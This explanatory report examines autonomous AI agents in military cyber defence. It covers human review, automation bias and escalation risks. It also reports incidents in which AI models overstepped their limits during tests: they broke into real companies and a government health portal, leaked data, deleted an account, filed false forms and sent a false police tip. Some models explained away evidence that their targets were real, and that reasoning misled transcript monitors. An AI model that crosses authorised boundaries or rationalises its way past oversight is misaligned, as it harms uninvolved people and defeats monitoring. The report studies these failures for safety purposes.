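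Army researchers used a similar distinction to design displays for people who work with autonomous systems. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes an agent that shows its current actions and plans, its reasoning, and the outcomes it predicts. Operators in simulated missions did better when the agent showed more of this information. But designers can only display what they know how to extract, and a learned system's reasons are much harder to extract than its actions.

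### Why the weights don't explain the behaviour

To choose an action, a neural network multiplies sensor readings by its weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through several layers. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but each one affects many decisions, and none corresponds to a rule such as "isolate a server that sends data abroad at night". Dotterrer and colleagues consider this lack of readable rules especially serious in cyber defence, because operators have to judge whether to intervene before a wrong action disrupts their own side's systems.

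An engineer can find out what a frozen neural network would do in one situation by running it on that input. Predicting its behaviour in general is harder because there are so many possible inputs. If a defender receives four yes-or-no readings from each of 13 machines, it could face 2⁵² different observations, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Testing a million of them every second would take more than 140 years. Real computer networks produce far more varied data, and an agent that remembers earlier events could respond differently to the same readings.

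A language-model agent can give reasons for its actions in English, but the same model generates those reasons, and they may leave out whatever actually led to the action. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

### What explanation tools add

*DeepXplain* (2026), a paper on explaining automated defences, describes three kinds of explanation for agents trained by reinforcement learning: feature attribution, summaries of the learned policy, and generated explanations. Feature attribution estimates how much each input influenced a decision. For example, suppose an agent scores the option of isolating a server at 0.9. If removing the reading for outgoing traffic lowers the score to 0.3, but removing the reading for failed logins lowers it only to 0.85, then outgoing traffic evidently influenced the decision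 more than failed logins did.

The engineer can then vary the traffic's size, time and destination one at a time. If the agent turns out to isolate any server that sends more than 40 GB, the engineer can predict that it will also isolate a server during a large backup. This method covers only cases close to those the engineer tried. A summary of the learned policy, such as "the agent usually restores servers before laptops", covers more cases but tends to omit the rare ones that cause surprises.

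Most explanation tools in cybersecurity explain a single prediction after it is made, according to *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. These explanations help an investigator more than an operator who has seconds to decide. Dotterrer and colleagues note that nobody has yet validated the main approaches in operational cyber defence. They also warn that too much explanation can overload people in high-risk work.

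A persuasive explanation can make supervision worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely too much on an AI, but reduced this overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can check an explanation that points to a particular line in a log, but a fluent paragraph about "anomalous behaviour" gives them nothing to check. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) found that the style of explanation affected analysts' trust, accuracy and workload, and argues that a good explanation should sometimes make people more sceptical.

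### Approving an action or stopping it

A person can supervise an agent by approving each action beforehand, or by watching it work and stopping it if necessary. An agent that needs approval waits if the person is distracted, but one that doesn't need it keeps acting. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which defend against missiles and aircraft, can work either way. They can identify threats and leave a person to decide whether to fire, or they can fire at anything that meets set conditions unless a person stops them.

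A kill switch is only useful if operators have time to use it. On FOE-Dreamer's test network, isolating a machine took less than a second. Project Griffin's kill switch, which must work within seconds, would be too slow to prevent such an action, though it could prevent the next one. It would be more useful against an agent that was rebuilding fifty machines one after another.

Approval gives people more control but takes a lot of staff. Suppose a unit runs 12 agents, each of which proposes one serious action every 2 minutes, and a proper review takes 5 minutes. The agents together make 6 proposals a minute, so the number of people reviewing at any moment is

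6 proposals per minute × 5 minutes per review = 30 reviewers

Staffing 30 desks around the clock would take 126 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave or illness. Proposals would still queue whenever several agents made them at once.

With only 10 reviewers, the unit could check 2 proposals a minute, and the backlog would grow by 4 a minute. After an hour, 240 actions would be waiting, and a new one would wait two hours for review. The reviewers could keep up only by spending 100 seconds on each proposal instead of 5 minutes, though every action would still be recorded as approved by a person.

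Many security teams already receive more alerts than they can review, even without agents. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two-thirds of security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks for attacks, cannot keep up. In many organisations, nearly half of the alerts are never investigated. At 5 minutes each, 3,000 alerts would occupy about ten people around the clock.

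The unit could reduce the number of reviewers it needs by reviewing fewer actions. If it let its agents carry out four-fifths of their proposals without approval, it would need 6 reviewers at a time instead of 30. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found support for this approach in an online fact-checking experiment, where the best arrangement automated the cases in which the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. In cyber defence, though, an agent may be confident but wrong because the network is unfamiliar or an intruder has fed it false evidence. Under this arrangement, those cases would skip review, although they are the ones a reviewer most needs to see.

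Analysts may not welcome partial automation. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be done either entirely by humans or entirely by machines.

### When people accept a machine's advice

Even with enough reviewers, some will approve bad actions because a machine recommended them. This tendency to rely too much on an automated system is called automation bias. It can also lead people to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and reports that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

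In the best-known military case, Patriot batteries misidentified two coalition aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and three people died. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that in some of that war's friendly-fire incidents, the system was set to require an operator to confirm the target, and the operator confirmed a wrong one. Operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Army guidance favoured automatic operation, the system had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and critics said the training relied on rote drills.

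Training may also reduce the bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wing and tail shapes. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries.

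In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. About half of the advice was correct, so these figures understate how often wrong advice misled people. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

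The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45% of rounds, which the study counts as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it appears to include people whose first answer was already right.

It is hard to know how much of the cadets' advantage came from military training, because they had volunteered, knew more about AI than the comparison group, and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". A little training may even increase automation bias. In an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that the bias was strongest among people who knew only a little about AI.

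The evidence on security analysts is more worrying. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent made by Microsoft, Bono's employer, with 167 professional analysts. Each analyst classified 25 e-mails as malicious or harmless. Some saw the agent's verdicts and brief reasons, while a control group worked without them. The agent had classified every e-mail in the collection correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and adding plausible reasons for the reversed ones.

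When the agent wrongly called a malicious e-mail safe, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. When it wrongly called a harmless e-mail malicious, the two groups had similar error rates (54% and 48%). Analysts seem to have checked the agent's "malicious" verdicts but accepted its "safe" ones. This was reasonable, because Bono had told them that the "safe" verdicts were right 95% of the time.

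Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing e-mails the agent has marked as safe, but the same numbers suggest that review could catch more than half of the malicious e-mails the agent misses. Suppose the agent misses 20 of every 100 malicious e-mails, which is close to Microsoft's own estimate. Without review, all 20 get through. If analysts review the e-mails marked as safe and can see the agent's verdicts, which biases them, about 9 of the 20 (46%) get through. If they cannot see the verdicts, only 3 or 4 do. Real misses might be harder to spot than the ones Bono created. Skipping the review may be sensible for large volumes of mostly harmless e-mail, but it is harder to justify when one missed intruder could disable an air base.

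Other research suggests the bias may not always be this strong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers judged subjects they had no stake in. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and their pay depended partly on accuracy.

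Field studies are harder to interpret. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent more than a year in one security operations centre and built an AI assistant with its analysts. The analysts reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports and became more comfortable trusting it as they shaped its behaviour. They may have reused its output so often because it was good, but the reuse rate doesn't measure how often they would have noticed a mistake.

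Improving an agent can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. According to a review that the West Point study cites, people miss more mistakes when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each action can check 96 in an eight-hour shift. If the agent is wrong once in a thousand actions, that reviewer will see a mistake about once every ten shifts and approve everything in between.

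*Trusting the Tool* describes one remedy, which is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. This reduces over-reliance but takes longer. If it lengthened each review from 5 minutes to 8, the unit with 12 agents would need 48 reviewers at once.

### The case that machines err less

People also make mistakes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft. Dotterrer and colleagues suggest that agents may reduce errors of this kind, because stress impairs human judgement but does not affect software in the same way.

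Evidence from ordinary security work also supports the argument. In the Microsoft trial, analysts working alone wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless e-mails that the agent had classified correctly, compared with 14% for analysts who saw its verdicts. And if nearly half of an organisation's alerts get no investigation, the alternative to using an imperfect agent on those alerts is leaving them unexamined.

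This is a strong case for machine advice and for letting agents handle work that people would never get to, but a weaker one for letting agents take serious actions alone. Aegis correctly identified the aircraft, but the decision to fire also depended on what the crew believed its pilot intended. An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Thirty tired reviewers will make different mistakes at different times, whereas 12 copies of one agent may all misread the same traffic within a minute.

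### Does low trust hold back deployment?

Dotterrer and colleagues at West Point argue that these problems reinforce one another. Operators can't trust agents whose decisions they can't interpret and whose failures they can't predict. Without that trust, organisations delay using the agents and never gain the experience needed to write good rules. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology, which puts defenders under pressure to deploy it before the original problems are solved. The result is a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. If this is right, better explanation tools alone won't close the gap.

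The argument comes from three months of expert discussion and a literature review, and the team did not measure how strongly each problem affects the others. Its weakest step is the claim that organisations without enough trust will "inevitably delay adoption". The Army already has agents searching the Pentagon's network every day, even though its own researchers describe a trust gap. Companies seem to behave similarly. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most of them rejected language models for core security decisions, and many of their worries were about relying too heavily on the models and missing attacks as a result. They were still strongly willing to adopt the models because competition left them few alternatives.

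The West Point argument also includes competitive pressure, so the Army's behaviour doesn't refute it. But the theory predicts both that distrust will delay deployment and that rivalry will force it, which makes it hard to test unless it also predicts which effect will be stronger. So far the Army has taken a middle course. Ceder reports that people watch agents perform routine tasks before the command lets any of them work alone. This could break the cycle, because limited use provides the experience needed to write good rules.

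*The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*, a Developments Today article that draws on reporting by Breaking Defense, describes a possible "risk continuum" in which human oversight would be the default in peacetime but could loosen during a wave of wartime attacks. Loosening oversight then makes some sense, because waiting for approval does the most harm when attacks arrive faster than people can review them. But the Army would be relying on records of routine peacetime tasks to judge how agents will behave against a determined enemy, at a time when its reviewers would be busiest and most frightened.

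## What unintended behaviour has already occurred?

Armed forces have published almost nothing about their learning agents going wrong on live networks. The best evidence comes from AI companies, which keep transcripts of what their agents write and do. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. The news prompted Anthropic to search its records.

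Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) is the most detailed account of what such a search found. It covers four Claude models and seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model plays the attacker and has to retrieve hidden information, the flag, from a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines had a working connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

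### Four models on the real internet

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four of the seven runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model failed to find the flag after about 1,800 actions, then came across a company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real, but it attacked anyway, downloading user records and deleting an account. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

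An unreleased research model lost its target when the test software shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It then broke into an unrelated company's systems. More than 450 actions after it began attacking neighbouring machines, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

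Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all run by security companies that examine new packages. One leaked a password, which the model used to enter that company's database. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, and later that the security scanners were scripted actors in the exercise.

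An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable during an exercise. It tried to end the exercise eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic is less worried about this case, largely because the model had tried to give up.

Three of the four models looked elsewhere after losing their assigned target or failing against it for a long time. Letting a model end a broken exercise without penalty may be an easy way to prevent this. When Anthropic reran the research model with that permission, the model ended the exercise every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

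### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic identified two faults in the models' behaviour. The first was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way favours carrying on. The second was recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

To measure the bias, the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged this only about 1% of the time. The gap was smaller for the research model while it was investigating the internet, at 66% for the copies and 31% for the original.

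The researchers also replayed the runs from chosen moments, sometimes after editing the record, to see what would change the outcome. Just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, they added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only a direct statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped that line of attack, and in 22% of those replays the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

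Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the company seemed real. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material without altering anything. An explicit ban in the operator's instructions cut it to zero. The model answered yes 75% of the time when the researchers asked whether it had permission, but always conceded that it had none when they asked who had given it.

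The researchers inserted a message into Mythos 5's record telling it to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity made it more likely to keep going, and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

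### How Anthropic revised its first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, had been less critical of the models. It called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The company argued that the models had attacked real systems mostly because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

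The July account also described it as somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped by itself. However, in replays from the moment when it stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

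Other parts of the first account still hold. The models did not break out of anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* was corrected to say so. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide their actions. Some of its evidence is uncertain, however. AI graders classified much of the material, and measurements of the models' internal activity only weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was less sure that it was in a simulation than its reasoning implied. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

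### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic then tried to reproduce the behaviour on a simulated internet. An AI auditor gave each model an exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. A separate test gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox.

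| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox in ordinary jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far less severe harm than Mythos 5, but somewhat more than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. On this test, the improvement looks more like recovery from one unusually bad model than steady progress. The improvement is clearer on the sandbox test. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking because the results depend on how the auditor works.

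It also warns that the rates of severe harm are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The models really were in a simulation, and in every run with severe harm, their reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake. This is somewhat reassuring about how they would act on a network they accepted as real, but less so because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way on the real internet.

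In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face case, none of the released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained towards reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it now regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy, so Anthropic released the version without them. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). A military customer could easily make the same choice, because an agent that gives up looks worse in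 a demonstration than one that keeps trying.

### Would a monitor have noticed?

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three cases it had studied in depth. One monitor, an AI that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. But removing the reasoning would have made the monitor worse at catching the research model, which it caught only because that model had written about the harm it caused.

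A filter that checks each action before it happens would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked too much like a normal exercise. Newer monitors, which can halt a run, reliably catch all these behaviours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced them at the end of August, so it isn't yet clear how well they handle kinds of failure their designers had not already seen.

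### Governments that found out late

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent retrieved some non-public data from the portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Like the models in the hacking tests, the agent was running without the usual safeguards.

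OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of runs. On 10 September it e-mailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the e-mail. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the disclosure had taken far too long, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). Searching billions of transcripts may explain the first 54 days of the delay, but it doesn't explain the 29 days between OpenAI recording the breach and telling the victim.

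Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident might have affected three other Australian government systems. The public evidence about those three is much weaker.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House. It considers these actions much less serious than the earlier break-ins and says their effects were minimal. Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that agents had sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August after practice versions of the site failed to load.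 In response, the White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of such behaviour.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October.

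The table shows how long the affected organisations were unaware of the incidents. The dates of the Hugging Face intrusion come from *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

| Affected organisation | Behaviour began | Organisation learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Companies in Anthropic's July report | April at the earliest | 27 July, from Anthropic | Up to 3 or 4 months |
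| Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September, by e-mail from OpenAI | 83 days |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October, from Anthropic | 81 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | Week of 13 July, by itself | Under a week |

Hugging Face is the exception because it detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had identified the culprit. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own models were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. For several days, OpenAI knew less about the attack than Hugging Face did. In a conflict, a government might have to decide how to respond during a similar delay.

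### What carries over to military agents

These cases do not predict how the US Army's agents will behave, because they mostly come from tests with safeguards switched off and from very large numbers of runs. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the seven runs, a rate of about one in 69 million. The Army also gives its agents narrow jobs and limited tools.

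But that rate is a poor guide to how an agent behaves in the wrong conditions, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no way to reach an outside system. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. In the replication, where every run gave the model an impossible task and an apparent way around it, Mythos 5 did severe harm in about four runs out of five. An armed force needs to know how often its own missions create these conditions. Such conditions seem likely to be fairly common in war, because targets disappear and information about who owns a machine can be wrong.

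The lack of safeguards in the three main cases may also matter less than it seems. Anthropic's misuse filters would have blocked all three almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack. Every legitimate order to an offensive military agent would set off the same filters, so its operators would have to remove or weaken them.

An order to attack removes another protection. Mythos 5 and the research model dropped a target when it became unmistakable that the target was real. A military agent would expect its targets to be real, so it would instead have to stop because it had no authorisation to attack that particular target. Opus 4.7 failed to do this, treating a similar name and a working connection as permission. This is a serious concern for ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents are supposed to find targets themselves and communicate as little as possible.

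Opus 4.7 obeyed an explicit ban in every replay, so precise orders should help. Ordinary code could also repeat those orders to the agent throughout a mission, without radio contact. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this works over thousands of actions, and the effect of a single reminder on Mythos 5 faded within three turns.

The hacking exercises are a weaker guide to how defensive agents will behave, because defensive agents have no orders to attack outsiders. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The Medicare case and the sandbox results make this less convincing. The agent in the Medicare case was another company's, but it was only doing research. Anthropic also suspects that models trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude that they are in one. The Army's agents start in a sandbox, so it would be worth testing whether they still assume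 they are in a simulation once they are on its live network.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. This time the model had been given internet access deliberately, so such behaviour does not require an accidental connection.

### What the public record leaves out

The companies decided which transcripts to search, what counted as serious and when to publish. Their searches could also miss cases. Anthropic's first search overlooked the Opus 4.6 case from January, which was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for METR. The wider search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts picked out by a first scan, and the experience with Mythos 5 shows that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer.

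A failure on a classified network would probably be classified too, so the lack of public military cases is very weak evidence that there have been none. The Army's statement that none of its agents have strayed is somewhat better evidence, but outsiders can't check it against transcripts.

Anthropic found its cases because it had kept the transcripts. The two companies it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents delete themselves, so there might be no transcripts to search after a mission.

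## Could a mistake spread to others or start a conflict?

A military agent's mistake can do harm beyond its own network by breaking the computers of people uninvolved in a dispute, or by convincing another government that it is under attack. Either can happen without the other. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017 without starting a war, while a probe that damages nothing could alarm a nuclear power.

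### How damage reaches bystanders

Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It also spread far beyond the plant. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Few of their owners suffered real damage, because Stuxnet sabotaged equipment only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. Its developers had also programmed it to stop spreading after a set date in June 2012.

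NotPetya had no comparable limits. In June 2017, attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The US and British governments later identified the attackers as Russian military hackers. The malware used stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows to move between machines, and scrambled their data beyond recovery. It spread to international companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and lost up to $300 million. NotPetya even hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

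On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike mistakenly sent customers a faulty update for the software that protects their computers. The update referred to a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, according to Microsoft. The fault did not spread from machine to machine and affected less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

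No learning system caused these incidents. Stuxnet and NotPetya followed instructions that people had written. CrowdStrike's product does use machine learning, but the file that caused the crashes contained ordinary detection rules.

### What learning would add or remove

A worm like NotPetya has a fixed set of methods, so a machine that is protected against all of them is safe. An agent that fails with one method can try another. Suppose that each machine an agent wrongly attacks leads it, on average, to r more. If r is below 1, the expected total is

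1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, one mistake affects 2 machines on average. At 0.9 it affects 10, and at 0.98 it affects 50. Once r exceeds 1, the spread can continue until the agent runs out of machines or someone stops it. If the agent gets slightly better at getting past obstacles, a mistake can therefore do much more damage.

Learning could also reduce the harm. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of the Natanz equipment to write their check, whereas a language-model agent could read the files on an unfamiliar machine, recognise that it belonged to a hospital and leave. But Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because the company's name resembled the target's. It would be safer to let the agent remove targets from a list that people had approved, but never add any.

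Defensive systems have a different problem, because one supplier's mistake can reach all its customers at once. In 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified a core Windows file as a virus and made customers' computers restart repeatedly. A person had approved that update. If a supplier pooled what its agents learned on different networks, one agent's mistaken conclusion about a legitimate program could reach every customer without anyone having written it down. The mistake might also take longer to notice than a crash.

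Agents that learned separately on each network would be less likely to fail together. However, engineers would then have no single faulty file to withdraw and might have to examine each agent individually.

### MonsterMind and the faked origin

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor who leaked many NSA documents, told Wired magazine about an NSA program called MonsterMind. It would look for traffic patterns that suggested a foreign cyber attack and could retaliate without human involvement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. Snowden objected that attackers can fake their origin. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

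This account is based on Snowden's statements. The NSA declined to comment on the specifics, and Snowden described the program as still in development, so the account is not evidence that the United States ever let software counterattack by itself.

The objection applies whether or not MonsterMind existed. If software identified the source of an attack correctly 95% of the time and responded to 200 attacks a year, it would hit the wrong party about ten times a year. An opponent who wanted to provoke a conflict between two other countries could make the error rate much higher.

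It is also unclear how much an automatic counterattack would achieve. Sean Sullivan, a consultant at the security company F-Secure, said that it works only against an adversary with something to lose, and that North Korea has little to lose beyond the servers it attacks from. He thought finding and fixing software flaws would achieve more for much less money, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA’s ‘MonsterMind’ Defense System Could Launch Cyber Counterattacks Against Hackers* reports.

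### Two defenders that misread each other

Two automated systems could start a conflict even if neither government wanted one. Suppose countries A and B both let their defensive agents act outside their own networks, and a criminal has secretly taken over one of B's military servers.

| Time | What happens | How the other side's agent interprets it |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The criminal uses B's server to scan A's network. | B is looking for a way in. |
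| 5 seconds | A's agent blocks B's traffic and breaks into the server to find out who controls it. | A is cutting communications and attacking. |
| 10 seconds | B's agent disables the machine in A that the intrusion came from. | B has moved from scanning to sabotage. |
| 15 seconds | A's agent disables the relay that carried B's commands. The relay also carries B's radar data. | A is blinding B's radar before an air raid. |

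B's commanders now see a failed radar and a log of three hostile acts by A. Every entry in the log is accurate, but it does not show that B's own server started the exchange.

The easiest place to break this loop is at 5 seconds, by requiring a person's approval before A's agent enters B's server. Blocking the traffic already protects A from the scan, so A loses little by waiting. The argument for speed is much weaker here than it is for isolating one of A's own machines.

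At 10 seconds, B's agent could disconnect the server under attack and wait while someone checks what that server had been doing. Ten minutes would probably be enough to find the scan. At 15 seconds, a person in A might ask what else the relay carries, though A may not have that information about a foreign network. And a tired reviewer who saw only a summary of B's actions might approve the response.

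The last chance to stop a mistake from starting a conflict is a call between the two governments. This works only if they have a working line and each side knows what its own agent has done. Either condition can fail. The Kremlin said in 2024 that a crisis hotline with the United States was not in use, and OpenAI did not know at first that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

Such a loop grows or dies out depending on how strongly each side responds. If each response is 20% stronger than the action that provoked it, one full exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Ten exchanges multiply it by about 38 and take 100 seconds at five seconds per response. If A still responds 20% more strongly but B never uses more than 80% of the force it receives, the product is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the conflict slowly fades. One cautious side can therefore stop the loop in principle,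 but nobody can measure the intensity of a cyber operation this precisely, and each side would be judging by what it thought it had seen.

A delay gives people time to intervene, though it doesn't change those multipliers. If B waited ten minutes before each response, the ten exchanges would take more than an hour and a half. Financial markets offer some evidence that even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down within minutes, an exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price then stabilised. However, nobody can pause the agents of two rival states the way that exchange could stop all the traders in its market at once.

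### War games with language models

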